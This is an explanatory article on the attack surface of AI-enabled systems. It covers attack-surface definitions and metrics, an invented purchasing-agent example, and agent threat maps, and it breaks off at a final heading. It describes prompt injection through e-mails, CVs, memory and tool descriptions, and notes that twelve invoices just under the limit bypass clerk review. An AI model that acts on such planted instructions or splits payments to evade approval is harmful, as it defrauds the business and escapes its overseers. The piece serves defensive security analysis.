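# The attack surface of AI-enabled systems: technical, social and economic weak points in cybersecurity

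## What an attack surface is and what an AI-enabled system adds to it

A system's attack surface is the set of parts that an adversary can use to put data in, take data out or change what the system does. For a web shop, that means the login page, the search box, the payment interface, the network ports that its server leaves open and the staff who can reset a password. An AI-enabled system is a product or service that uses a machine-learning model for some of its tasks. Its attack surface includes everything an ordinary system's does, plus the model, the data used to train it and the text or images it processes.

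The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an attack surface, roughly, as the points on the boundary of a system, or of its environment, where an attacker can try to get in, have an effect or pull data out. The term has not always had this meaning in security. Michael Howard brought it into software security in 2003, in a Microsoft magazine for programmers. In *Attack Surface Definitions*, Theisen, Munaiah and colleagues (2018) reviewed 644 works that used the term and found that 71 percent neither defined it nor cited a definition. They also found 48 definitions and sorted the ones that other authors had cited into six families, some of which contradict each other. If the surface is a list of available features, a Windows machine that runs 50 services has a larger one than a machine that runs 30. If it is the set of vulnerabilities that an outsider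 can reach, a system without vulnerabilities has no attack surface at all. This last definition suits AI badly, because nobody can list the flaws of a trained model in advance. NIST's definition avoids that problem. Under it, a stranger's e-mail belongs to the surface because a stranger wrote it, whether or not anyone has yet found an e-mail that does harm. Formal metrics, which try to put a number on the surface, can also start from NIST's definition.

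### Basic security vocabulary

An entry point is a place where outside data enters the system, and an attack vector is one route across the surface. The book chapter *AI Threats*, from No Starch Press, uses the author's phone as an example. Someone could steal it, rig its charging station, intercept its Wi-Fi traffic or send a text message with a malicious link. These are different vectors against the same device, and every app the owner installs adds more.

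A trust boundary is a line at which a system should check data or commands before relying on them. The chapter's diagram of a model that customers use over the internet has two such boundaries. The customer's browser, which the operator trusts little, is outside the outer boundary. The interface that checks logins and permissions is between the two, and the model and databases, which the operator trusts most, are behind the inner one. A login check controls who may send a request, but not what the text of the request will do once the model processes it. That text has to cross both boundaries because the model is there to process it.

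*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) uses the definition of "vulnerability" from the CERT Coordination Center, a body at Carnegie Mellon University that handles reports of software flaws. It covers any conditions or behaviours that let someone break a security policy, written or unwritten, so it includes more than programming errors. A vulnerability may be a fault of configuration, such as a system directory that anyone can write to. It may be a mistake in the code, such as the buffer overflow (a write past the end of reserved memory) found in the machine-learning library TensorFlow. It may also lie in a communication protocol or an algorithm, in which case everything that implements the protocol or relies on the algorithm inherits it. The usual process of assigning catalogue numbers and issuing patches worked for the TensorFlow bug. Weaknesses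 that come from the way models learn are flaws in the algorithm, and by 2020 that process had hardly been used for such flaws since the 2008 attacks on MD5, a function for fingerprinting files.

A threat model, unlike an attack surface, describes who the attacker is, what they want, and what they know and can reach. *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), an early survey of machine-learning security, compares two attackers of a network intrusion detection system, an insider with access to the detection model and someone who can only listen to the network traffic. Both face the same surface, but the insider knows far more and can work out in advance what the model will miss. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a NIST taxonomy of attacks, calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system and black-box when they have little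 or none. It describes black-box attacks as the most practical, since the attacker needs only the interface that every customer gets. The white-box assumption is mainly useful for testing a defence against the worst possible attacker.

Security protects three properties: confidentiality (only the right people obtain information), integrity (nobody alters data or behaviour without authority) and availability (the system works when its users need it). Papernot and colleagues apply all three to machine learning. An attacker breaks confidentiality by recovering a model's parameters, which may be valuable intellectual property, or the records used to train it, such as patients' files. An attacker breaks integrity by making the model produce outputs of the attacker's choosing. Attacks on availability keep users from getting meaningful outputs, and Vassilev and colleagues include inputs that use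 as much computing time as possible. For models that generate text or images, they add a fourth aim, misuse, in which someone, often an ordinary customer, tries to get an output that the system's owner has prohibited.

### How a classifier and an agent work

A classifier sorts inputs into categories, for instance programs into malicious and harmless. Papernot and colleagues write it as a function $h_\theta(x)$. Here $x$ is the input, in the form of a list of numbers called features, and $\theta$ is the list of parameters, or weights, that determine the answer. Training starts from $n$ examples $x_i$ with known labels $y_i$ and looks for the weights that make the average error

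$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(h_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

as small as possible, where $\ell$ measures how far an answer lies from the right label. The developer then measures accuracy on examples that training did not use, fixes the weights and puts the model to work on new inputs. Attackers have an opening at both stages: whoever can slip examples into the training data can shift $\theta$, and whoever supplies the new input can choose $x$. A good test score offers little protection against a chosen input. The score is an average over ordinary data, and a classifier could in principle reach 100 percent while getting a great many inputs wrong that ordinary data never contains. An attacker is free to send exactly those.

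A large language model is also a function with weights, but it takes text as input and predicts the text that comes next, piece by piece. Developers first train it on enormous amounts of text from the internet and then adjust it with sample answers and human ratings. After that the weights usually stay fixed, so any information needed for a particular job must be in the model's context, which is all the text it receives at one time. An AI agent is a large language model that a program connects to tools. The program assembles a context from the deployer's standing instructions, the user's request and other material, and runs the model on it. If the output contains a request for a tool, such as a web search or a bank transfer, the program carries it out, adds the result to the context and runs the model again, until the task is done. In retrieval, the program searches a collection of documents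 and copies the matches into the context. Memory is text that the program saves from one task and copies into the context of later ones.

All this text reaches the model through a single channel. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the weaknesses of language-model applications to that fact, and compare it to the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a website runs what a visitor typed into a form as a database command. Training can teach a model to weigh the deployer's instructions differently from a sentence in a stranger's e-mail, but no hard barrier separates the two, and why models obey planted text at all is disputed. An ordinary mail program also handles hostile text, but mostly just displays it. An agent can act on it, and the permissions of the agent's tools limit how much harm the action can do. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic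 AI services* (2026), guidance from six cyber-security agencies in five countries, describes one such pattern, long known as the "confused deputy", in which a person with few rights words a request so that an agent with many rights does what the person could not. The agencies add that tools, outside data sources and memory each widen the attack surface.

### An invented example: the purchasing assistant

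A hypothetical wholesaler uses an AI agent as its purchasing assistant. The agent reads e-mail from suppliers, searches the web, remembers past orders and can pay invoices of up to 5,000 dollars. A clerk approves larger ones.

Suppose a supplier e-mails an invoice for 3,200 dollars. The program copies the e-mail into the context. The model outputs a request for the supplier's past orders, and the program fetches them from memory. One of them matches the invoice, so the model then outputs a payment request. The payment software checks the amount against the 5,000-dollar limit and sends the money. If the invoice had been for 6,400 dollars, it would have gone into the clerk's queue. The system therefore has one trust boundary where the e-mail enters the context and another where the model's output turns into a payment. The payment boundary is much easier to guard, because any program can compare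 an amount with a limit, while no program can reliably tell an honest e-mail from a manipulative one. But the limit applies to each invoice separately, so twelve invoices of 4,900 dollars would move 58,800 dollars without the clerk seeing any of them.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a similar hypothetical case. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, e-mail and contracts, and reviews the agent's permissions only at the start. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then modifies contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent did everything. The agencies generally advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and a wholesaler that lets an agent pay bills has arguably already gone beyond that advice.

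The assistant's entry points fall into four groups: the model, the software and hardware around it, the people, and the outside parties who profit from steering it. The groups are separate because different people can do something about each.

Attackers can reach the model through its training data, its weights file and its context, which includes the supplier's e-mail, the web pages and the saved orders. The developer controls the training and the weights, though not completely. Vassilev and colleagues explain that a training set may be only a list of web addresses, so an attacker who buys one of the listed domains can replace what the developer will download. The wholesaler can see none of this. It writes the standing instructions and chooses which sources to connect, but outsiders write much of the remaining context. If the program saves part of a supplier's e-mail with the order, an instruction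 planted in that e-mail may re-enter the context months later.

The software and hardware around the model comprise the mail connection, the search tool, the order database, the payment interface and the secret key that gives access to it, third-party code libraries, and the servers that everything runs on. The wholesaler decides what to install and which permissions to grant, while its vendors and cloud provider control the rest. Much of the danger is old. No Starch Press describes a case in which an attacker breaks into the maker of a database product, and the product's next automatic update lets the attacker into a customer's system. Among newer dangers, the Australian Signals Directorate warns of attackers who publish tools under names that resemble legitimate ones, and of systems that check permissions only at start-up, so that an agent keeps acting on an approval that should have expired.

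The attack surface also includes the clerk, the administrator who sets the limit, and anyone else at the company who can give the assistant instructions. An attacker can write to them or phone them, and can also reach the clerk through the assistant, by influencing the summary that appears beside a large invoice. The wholesaler controls their training, workload and authority, but has less control over their attention when they are busy. Recognising an attack is also hard, because an assistant that suddenly favours a new supplier may have been manipulated or may have found a better price. *Cybersecurity Management of AI Systems* (Shukla, Parada and Pearlson, 2021) reports interviews with developers, managers and security specialists, one of whom asked how an operator is to distinguish a system that is "just acting up" from one under attack.

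The remaining group is outside parties who profit from steering the assistant, including suppliers who want the order, sellers and marketers whose pages the search tool finds, and fraudsters with false invoices. They reach the assistant through the same e-mails and web pages, but a seller who words a product page to suit the assistant has not broken into anything. Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate describes a small version of this effect, in which agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions. The wholesaler doesn't control any of these parties, but it can write terms into its supplier contracts and decide whose mail and pages the assistant processes. Shukla and colleagues count five components of an AI system that can serve as attack surfaces: data management, the model, communication between the parts, the human factor, and the whole system with its context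 of use. Businesses with a stake in the output would have to fit in the last one. They deserve their own category, since a wholesaler could fix every defect in its software and still face many sellers with a reason to influence what it buys.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can show what follows from stated assumptions, including that a certain defence cannot work, but Vassilev and colleagues note that widely used machine-learning algorithms have no security proofs of the strongest kind known in cryptography. A successful laboratory attack shows that something is possible against a particular model in a particular set-up, but a failed one shows little, since an attacker with more time or luck might succeed. Experiments on people can measure how often participants miss a bad invoice and whether a warning helps, though usually no real money is at stake. Scans count the systems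 that are open on the internet but cannot by themselves show whether anyone has broken in. Field observation records real attempts, but often not whether they worked. An incident report can follow one case from entry to damage, but a collection of reports gives no reliable rate, because many victims never publish. Surveys and interviews record what people know, believe and are willing to admit. Shukla and colleagues held 20 interviews in 15 organisations, which is enough to learn what worries managers but far too few to estimate how common any attack is.

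## Formal measures of attack surface and their limits for machine learning

A formal measure expresses an attack surface as a number, so that developers can check whether a new version of a program exposes more to attackers than the old one. In early 2003, Michael Howard of Microsoft listed 17 features of Windows that attackers had often used, such as open network connections and guest accounts, and used them to score seven versions of Windows. Later work replaced his list with a general formula. That formula can still be calculated for an AI agent, but several of its assumptions no longer hold.

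### Counting attack opportunities in Windows

Howard, Pincus and Wing (2003), in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, developed a theory for Howard's count. They counted features that give an attacker an opportunity. A count of bugs would leave out those nobody has found, and a count of security bulletins seemed no better, since a bulletin covers a product and not how a particular machine is set up.

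The theory treats both the system and the attacker as state machines. A state machine consists of states, some of which are starting states, and actions that lead from one state to another. Here a state records the value of every resource, meaning every running program and every piece of data. The system and the attacker share some resources, such as a network connection, and together they form one larger machine. The attacker's goal is a condition on the states of that larger machine, for instance that the attacker has administrator rights on a certain computer. An attack is a sequence of actions that reaches the goal and uses at least one vulnerability, and vulnerabilities come from the gap between what a system does and what its designers intended:

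$$\mathrm{Vul}=\mathrm{Beh}(\mathrm{Actual})\setminus\mathrm{Beh}(\mathrm{Intended})$$

$\mathrm{Beh}$ is the set of all runs that a machine allows. In the paper's example, a program should process any text of up to 512 characters and report an error for anything longer. If the programmer forgets to check the length, a longer text can make the machine run code hidden in the text. That run is part of the machine's actual behaviour but not its intended behaviour.

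The attack surface has three dimensions: targets and enablers, channels and protocols, and access rights. Targets are the programs or data that the attacker wants to control, and enablers are those the attacker uses to reach them. Channels connect the attacker to the system, and protocols are the rules for those connections. Access rights determine who may do what to each resource. For example, a Microsoft bulletin of February 2002 described a flaw in the Windows component that displays web pages. An attacker could reach the flaw through a web page in the browser or a formatted e-mail in the mail program Outlook Express. Both attacks had the same target but used different channels. Outlook Express was only an enabler, although people usually took it for the target.

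"Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces" adds three script engines to Howard's list, for a total of 20 attack vectors. Each instance of a vector adds a weight to the total score. An open network socket adds 1.0. A Windows service adds 0.4, plus 0.8 if it runs by default and another 0.9 if it runs with administrator rights. The paper compares five configurations: Windows NT 4.0 and Windows Server 2003, each with and without Microsoft's web server, and Windows 2000, which has the web server on by default. Applying Microsoft's security checklists lowered the score of NT 4.0 with the web server from 598.3 to 395.4, and that of Windows 2000 from 342.2 to 305.1. The Code Red worm of 2001 did not affect machines set up according to the checklists. This fits the scores but is weak support for them, because Howard had picked his vectors from the history of attacks on Windows.

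The paper acknowledges that two systems can get the same total while being exposed in quite different ways, for example if one has many open sockets and no badly protected files and the other has the reverse. It recommends comparing systems one vector at a time, and only if they face the same threat, which rules out comparing Windows with Linux. It also notes that the sum treats its parts as independent, so a socket that belongs to a service with administrator rights counts the same as one that belongs to a harmless service.

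### The damage potential-effort ratio

*An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata, Tan and colleagues, 2007) replaced the list of known attack features with a definition based on how data moves. Its units are methods, the individual functions in a program's code. A method is a direct entry point if someone outside the system calls it with data, if it reads stored data, or if it calls another system and receives an answer. It is an indirect entry point if another method passes it such data. Exit points are the methods that send data out, directly or indirectly. The attack surface is the triple $\langle M, C, I\rangle$. Here $M$ contains every method that lets data in or out, $C$ contains the channels, and $I$ contains the untrusted data items, meaning stored items, such as files, that both the system and the attacker can use.

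Counting the members of each set would treat them all alike, so each one gets a damage potential-effort ratio. The damage potential $d$ is the harm an attacker can do through the resource, and the effort $e$ is the work of acquiring the right to use it. The measure is then

$$\Big\langle \sum_{m\in M}\frac{d(m)}{e(m)},\ \ \sum_{c\in C}\frac{d(c)}{e(c)},\ \ \sum_{i\in I}\frac{d(i)}{e(i)}\Big\rangle .$$

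The value of $d$ depends on a method's privilege, a channel's protocol or a data item's type. In all three cases, $e$ depends on the access rights the attacker needs first. The person doing the measuring chooses the numbers. In a measurement of two mail servers, $d$ was 5 for methods that run with full control of the machine (root) and 3 for methods that run with an ordinary user's rights. The effort $e$ was 1 if anyone can call the method, 3 if it requires a login and 4 if it requires an administrator's login. A root method that anyone can call therefore adds 5 to the first term, but would add 5/3 if it required a login.

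They measured two servers for reading mail over the IMAP protocol and two for transferring files over FTP.

| Server | Methods | Channels | Data items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courier (mail) | 522.00 | 2.25 | 72.13 |
| Cyrus (mail) | 383.60 | 3.25 | 66.50 |
| ProFTPD (files) | 312.99 | 1.00 | 18.90 |
| Wu-FTPD (files) | 392.33 | 1.00 | 17.60 |

The counts and weights printed in the study actually give 473.67 for Courier's methods and 322.00 for ProFTPD's, but neither error changes a ranking. Cyrus has the smaller surface in methods and data, while Courier has the smaller one in channels because Cyrus opens an extra connection for users to edit their mail filters. Neither has the smaller attack surface overall. An administrator worried about an intruder gaining higher privileges on the machine would compare the methods and choose Cyrus.

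The invented numbers can change which of two systems has the larger measured attack surface. Manadhata and colleagues varied the gaps between successive privilege values and between successive access values from 1 to 20. Courier's attack surface was larger than Cyrus's for almost every combination because Courier has many more entry and exit points. The ranking of the file servers was less stable. With a privilege gap of 2 and an access gap of 17, ProFTPD scored 349.7 and Wu-FTPD 444.6. With a privilege gap of 17 and an access gap of 6, the ranking reversed without any change to the software, with ProFTPD scoring 1785.3 and Wu-FTPD 1672.1.

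To test the ideas behind the measure, the team surveyed 20 experienced Linux administrators. Seventy percent agreed that the ratio indicates how likely attackers are to use a resource, and 90 percent accepted privilege as a sign of damage potential. Only 45 percent accepted a channel's protocol or a data item's type as such a sign. Those who objected argued that the danger of a file or connection depends on the method that processes its data. The team also examined 110 Microsoft security bulletins from 2004 to 2006 and found that severity ratings rose with the privilege of the affected method and fell with the access rights an attacker needed. Microsoft bases those ratings on impact and difficulty, so the result mainly shows that the measure agrees with Microsoft's judgement. The team did not check any scores against real attacks. Its best field evidence is an anecdote about the Sasser worm,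 which entered through a Windows network interface that anyone could reach. Microsoft had restricted that interface to local administrators in Windows Server 2003, and the worm did not affect that version.

Few researchers used the measure as a tool. In the review of definitions by Theisen and colleagues, a 2011 article by Manadhata and Wing on the same metric is the most cited source, with 43 citations. But 352 of the 644 works discussed attack surfaces only in theory, and just 41 applied the phrase to program packages, files or functions.

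### The purchasing assistant before and after the model

The same arithmetic works for the hypothetical wholesaler. Suppose that before the wholesaler had an AI agent, a clerk read suppliers' e-mails in an ordinary mail program and paid every invoice by hand. A function has privilege 5 if it can pay money, 3 if it can change order records, and 1 if it only handles messages. Its effort is 1 if anyone can reach it and 3 if it requires a staff login. These values are illustrative, on roughly the scale of the mail-server study.

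The old system has six functions: two that receive and send mail, two that read and change orders, and two that make a payment and read the bank's confirmation. Its methods term is

$$2\cdot\tfrac{1}{1}+2\cdot\tfrac{3}{3}+2\cdot\tfrac{5}{3}=7.33 .$$

The agent brings four more functions, two for searching the web and two for calling the model and reading its output. All ten functions now run in a program that can pay, and text from a stranger's e-mail can influence what each of them does, so each scores 5/1. Staff can still open orders and pay large invoices themselves. Manadhata's team counted a method again for every further combination of privilege and access rights, so those four functions keep their old scores as well:

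$$10\cdot\tfrac{5}{1}+2\cdot\tfrac{3}{3}+2\cdot\tfrac{5}{3}=55.33 .$$

Channels have a damage potential of 1, with an effort of 1 if anyone can use them and 4 if they require a login. The old system has a mail connection (1) and separate connections for staff and for the bank (0.25 each). The agent adds the search tool's web connection (1) and a connection to the company that runs the model (0.25). Data items also have a damage potential of 1, with an effort of 1 if they are open to anyone, 3 if they are open to staff and 5 if they are open to administrators. The old system has a mailbox that any sender can fill (1), an order database (0.33) and a settings file (0.20). The agent saves text from strangers' e-mails in the order database, so the database counts a second time as an item open to anyone (1). The agent also has a file of standing instructions (0.20) and reads the web, which is counted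 here as a single item (1), although this greatly understates its contribution.

| Term | Without the model | With the agent | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | 7.33 | 55.33 | 7.5 times |
| Channels | 1.50 | 2.75 | 1.8 times |
| Data items | 1.53 | 3.73 | 2.4 times |

The methods term grows most, by 48 points. New functions account for 20 of these points. The other 28 come from functions the wholesaler already had, because the agent connects the mail functions, which were harmless but open to strangers, to the powerful payment functions, which strangers could not reach before. The calculation does not include the 5,000-dollar limit on automatic payments. One could lower the agent's privilege from 5 to 4 to account for the limit, which would reduce the methods term to 45.33, but the method provides no way to decide whether 4 is right.

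### Maps of machine-learning and agent attack surfaces

Research on machine learning mostly uses the term "attack surface" without calculating a measure of it. Papernot and colleagues define the surface along the path that data takes through a system. The system collects input from sensors or databases, converts it to digital features and runs the model on them, and then something or someone acts on the output. In a driverless car, a camera records a road sign, the model classifies the pixels as a stop sign, and the car brakes. An attacker can interfere with the collection and processing of the data, corrupt the model or tamper with the output. Collecting training data creates another surface, and attackers can slowly manipulate a model that keeps learning while in use by feeding it crafted inputs, as defenders of spam filters have often seen. This definition covers attacks that the 2007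 triple leaves out. For example, an attacker can send data into the car by altering a road sign, which is not a function, a file or a network connection.

Maps of the attack surface have become more detailed with the arrival of AI agents. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *The Attack Surface of Agentic AI*, mark ten surfaces on a diagram of an agent. They group the routes of attack by the part of the system the attacker uses, such as the text the agent reads, its document collection, tools, cloud accounts, memory, fellow agents or supply chain. They also draw a causal threat graph, in which the nodes are stages of the agent's work and an arrow means that one stage can influence the next. One typical path runs from a planted web page through the model to a harmful tool call. This is an example of prompt injection, in which text makes a model follow an attacker's instructions.

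The graph leads to a new measure, the privilege escalation distance. If $U$ is the set of untrusted inputs and $\Pi$ the set of privileged actions, the distance is the length of the shortest path from one to the other:

$$\mathrm{PED}=\min_{u\in U,\ \pi\in\Pi}\mathrm{dist}(u,\pi).$$

A longer path means more barriers. For the purchasing assistant, the path has three steps: from e-mail to context, from context to model output, and from model output to payment. If a clerk had to approve every payment, there would be four. Since the clerk sees only invoices above 5,000 dollars, the shortest path skips the clerk and the distance stays at three. All steps count equally by default, so an exact software check and a tired clerk's glance each add one step.

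Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose several further measures. The unsafe action rate is the share of test scenarios in which the agent breaks a policy, so it depends heavily on who chose the scenarios. The retrieval risk score is a weighted average of the riskiness of the documents the agent has fetched. An average is an odd choice because a single hostile page may be enough to redirect the agent, yet with equal weights, nine harmless pages and one thoroughly hostile page score 0.1, the same as ten slightly doubtful pages. Cost-exploit susceptibility is the expected financial loss under a given attacker strategy, but its cost function covers only computing, storage and data traffic, so including a fraudulent invoice would require an extra term. Two other measures are how long an incident lasts before someone or something stops it and how long it takes until half of all vulnerable installations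 have a fix.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) divides an agent into seven layers: the model, its reasoning, memory, tools, coordination with other agents, the ecosystem of outside software, and governance, which includes logs and accountability. A second axis classifies attacks by the time between planting and harm: within one run of the model, within one session, in a later session, or with no such limit, as with a hidden trigger trained into the weights. If a supplier's e-mail leaves an instruction in the order database in March and the purchasing assistant obeys it in September, the attack belongs to the later-session class. The 2007 triple does not distinguish such a delayed attack from an immediate one.

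Chu sorted 116 papers into the 28 cells of this grid, placing some in more than one, for 144 assignments in total. Only 9 of these, or 6.3 percent, fell in the six cells that combine the top three layers with the two slowest time classes, where Chu sees the most severe threats. Chu did the sorting alone and treats every cell count as uncertain by at least one. The grid measures how much researchers have published, so a system's owner can't use it to determine how exposed that system is.

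Chu's more ambitious claim is that a defence at one layer does nothing against an attack at another. The proof assumes that the defence reads only its own layer's kind of data and that the attack puts its payload only into a different kind. The conclusion follows almost immediately, because the attack changes nothing that the defence reads. Chu argues that most deployed defences do read a single kind of data. But the planted sentence in the purchasing assistant is ordinary text in the e-mail, the context and the saved order, so a filter at any of these places might catch it.

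*Risky-Bench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) offers a third map, with five surfaces arranged by how much access the attacker has. It is designed for agents that order food, help in shops and book travel. The three maps classify the same attack differently. A web page with a planted instruction belongs to the text the agent reads in Dehghantanha and Homayoun's scheme, to the tool layer in Chu's, and to the external environment in *Risky-Bench*. These differences do little harm when people use a map as a checklist, but a count of surfaces from one map can't be compared with a count from another.

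### Where the formula fits badly

Howard's team called data that some program can interpret and carry out "executables", and counted the interpreting program separately. That made defences easy to describe. Turning off macros in a word processor, for example, removes the interpreter for one type of data. An agent's model can act on plain sentences, so all the text it reads is potentially executable, and switching off the interpreter would mean switching off the agent. *PACE* (2026), a paper on controlling agents' tools, points out that even a tool's description can carry an attack. The set $I$ of untrusted data items therefore has no sensible size. The calculation above counted the web as one item, but counting it as a billion pages would have been just as defensible. The administrators' objection in 2007, that data is only as dangerous as whatever processes it, applies much more strongly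 to agents.

The definition of a vulnerability is similarly hard to apply, because it requires a statement of intended behaviour. That statement is easy to write when the rule is a 512-character limit, but nobody has a comparable rule for telling a supplier's legitimate request from a manipulative one.

Effort is also harder to measure. The formula defines it as the work of acquiring access rights, which has a value of 1 for e-mail because anyone can send one. The real work is finding words that the model will act on, and the difficulty of doing so varies from model to model. Zheng and colleagues ran seven agents on the same simulated services, and average attack success rates ranged from 25 to 60 percent. All seven would have received the same score from a triple built on functions, connections and files.

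Privileges pose a different difficulty. Manadhata's team could handle a program that gives up its root privilege at a fixed line of code, by scoring the functions before and after that line separately. An agent's authority can depend on how far it has got with a task. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, therefore measure the surface at every step. If $V_t$ is the set of tools that the model can call at step $t$, the weighted surface is

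$$\mathrm{WAS}(V_t)=\sum_{i\in V_t}\mathrm{risk}(i),$$

where a read-only tool scores 0, a tool with reversible effects 1, and a tool that sends, deletes or pays 4. Suppose the purchasing assistant can read mail, search the web and look up orders (0 each), save a note (1), send mail (4) and pay (4). With every tool available all the time, the surface is 9 at every step, including the step at which the agent reads a stranger's e-mail. If the software withholds the last three tools during reading and offers only the payment tool once it has matched the invoice to an order, the surface is 0 and later 4.

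This only works if the attacker cannot fake the match. Iyer and Babu require that the facts that unlock a tool come from trusted checks, never from the text of an e-mail. In their tests, the protection collapsed when planted text could forge those facts. Their score also does not cover misuse of a tool after it has been properly unlocked. For example, a false invoice that matches a real order would still go through.

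They also concede that scoring tools one by one misses dangerous combinations. Every sum in this section has the same flaw, because a tool always adds the same amount, whatever else the agent can do. An agent may be safe with either a tool that reads confidential contracts or a tool that sends mail, but with both it could send the contracts to an outsider. Combinations can also break access rules without data leaving the company. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) gives the example of a database tool that is cleared for confidential records and passes them to a planning tool that isn't, even though each call is permitted on its own.

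*When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) measures how common such combinations are among skills, which are add-on packages that give agents new abilities, from a public collection called ClawHub. An automatic check compared 211,575 pairs, in which each skill was safe by itself, against ten forbidden patterns and flagged 22.25 percent of the pairs. After a review by two language models and a human, the researchers estimated that about 18 percent of the flagged pattern matches were real risks, with a confidence interval from 11 to 27 percent. Most matches were therefore false alarms, but scanning skills individually would have missed all the real risks. The 211,575 pairs come from 651 skills, and doubling the number of skills would roughly quadruple the number of pairs to check. Checking groups of three would add more work.

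A measure could instead record how far the harm spreads. *Data Agents Under Attack* (2026), a study of agents that analyse data, defines blast radius as the highest level, on a five-level scale, that any unauthorised effect of an attack reaches. This measure covers combinations because it is based on the outcome of the whole attack. But the levels are only a ranking. Level four is worse than level two but not necessarily twice as bad, so dividing a level by effort or adding up the levels of several tools gives no meaningful result.

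These measures hardly account for people. The 2007 model has a single user, who is the attacker. The wholesaler's clerk appears only as an access value of 3, which represents the effort of obtaining a staff login. An attacker who phones the clerk, or gets a misleading summary placed beside an invoice, needs no login. Manadhata's team also left out incentives deliberately. They made no assumptions about who attacks, so that designers could use the measure before a product had any attackers, and they left financial loss out of damage potential, though their framework would allow it. Two companies with identical software therefore get identical triples, even if one pays out a thousand times as much money and attracts far more fraudsters. The measure also has no term for a seller whose product page flatters the purchasing agent, so that page adds no more to the score than any other web page would.

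### Comparing two designs

A fair defense of these measures is that their inventors meant them only for comparison. Howard and colleagues wanted to know whether one version of a system is more exposed than another in the same environment, and designers of agents often need to know the same thing.

Suppose the wholesaler considers a cautious version of its assistant. It reads mail, searches the web and updates orders, but only drafts payments, and the clerk makes them. Eight functions now run with privilege 3 and remain open to influence from strangers, and the staff's own functions score as before:

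$$8\cdot\tfrac{3}{1}+2\cdot\tfrac{3}{3}+2\cdot\tfrac{5}{3}=29.33 .$$

That is slightly more than half of the 55.33 for the version that pays by itself. Unlike the ranking of the two file servers, this ranking holds for any values that score the right to pay higher than the right to change a record. Differences between models also no longer matter if the designer assumes that a model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise operators to do. The agent's permissions then determine how much harm is possible, and the formula does describe permissions.

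The suppliers and their motives are the same in both designs, so leaving them out does not distort the comparison much. Leaving out the clerk matters more, because the cautious version sends every invoice to the clerk. If that means 200 approvals a day instead of ten, some of the gain may disappear without any change in the score. The comparison is more reliable when neither design changes the clerk's job, for example when both pay the same invoices but one withholds the payment tool until the software has matched the invoice to an order.

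## Arguments over whether the model or the software around it is the weaker point

A designer who assumes that a model may follow any malicious instruction no longer relies on it for protection. Security specialists disagree about whether that assumption is right and how much it matters. Some argue that language models have a flaw nobody can repair. Others expect intruders to keep exploiting unpatched software and careless configurations, whether or not a system contains a model. The wholesaler has to take a side in practice, because money spent on a more resistant model cannot go toward securing its servers or redesigning the assistant.

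### Instructions and data in one sequence

SQL injection, in which a website runs a visitor's text as a database command, can be reliably prevented with parameterised queries. The program sends the command with an empty slot and sends the visitor's text separately. The database works out the command's structure before it looks at the text, so it can only treat the text as a value to search for. This holds for every input, including ones no attacker has tried yet.

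*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 blog post by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that a language model has no separate place for data, because everything it reads arrives as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). In the post's example, a recruiter's system instructs a model to score CVs against a list of requirements. If a candidate hides a sentence in a CV asking the model to approve it, that sentence reaches the model in the same form as the recruiter's instruction. Developers can put markers around the CV or train the model to give the recruiter's words more weight. David C thinks such measures can make attacks harder, but the markers are also tokens. Filters for suspicious phrases are weaker still, since an attacker can reword a request in many ways.

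The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) points out that language models are useful because they follow instructions in ordinary language, and that this also makes them vulnerable. He distrusts filters that vendors advertise as catching 95 percent of attacks, because he considers that rate a failing grade in web security. If each of twenty differently worded e-mails had an independent 5 percent chance of getting past such a filter, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 64 percent.

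Language models lack the kind of guarantee that parameterised queries give, but this doesn't establish how often attacks must succeed. People also receive instructions and information in the same stream of words, and a clerk who reads "approve this invoice at once" in a stranger's letter usually knows that the stranger isn't the boss. A model might become about as good as a careful clerk, or better, at recognising who has the authority to give instructions. Only tests can settle how low the success rate of attacks can go.

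### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an older version of the problem. In the late 1970s, Hardy worked at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write any file there. The billing records were in the same directory. A customer who had no permission to change the billing file named it as the place for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it.

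Hardy could find no faulty line in the compiler. The code had been correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when Tymshare granted the extra permission. The compiler had authority from two sources, its customer and its owner, and could not indicate which one it was using. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry the right to write to it. Customers would pass the compiler a capability for their debugging file, but a customer with no right to the billing file could not pass a capability for it.

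The purchasing assistant is in the compiler's position, with the supplier as the customer and the payment interface as the billing file. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) likewise warns that a valid credential does not establish which actions are authorised, and tells security teams to verify on whose behalf an agent acts. But Hardy's remedy is hard to apply to a language model. In a compiler, separate pieces of code write the statistics and the debugging output, so a programmer can give each the right authority. A model's request for a payment depends on its whole context. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. The resulting advice is to limit what a confused model can do and, where the remaining risk is too high, perhaps not to use a language model at all.

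### The case for looking outside the model

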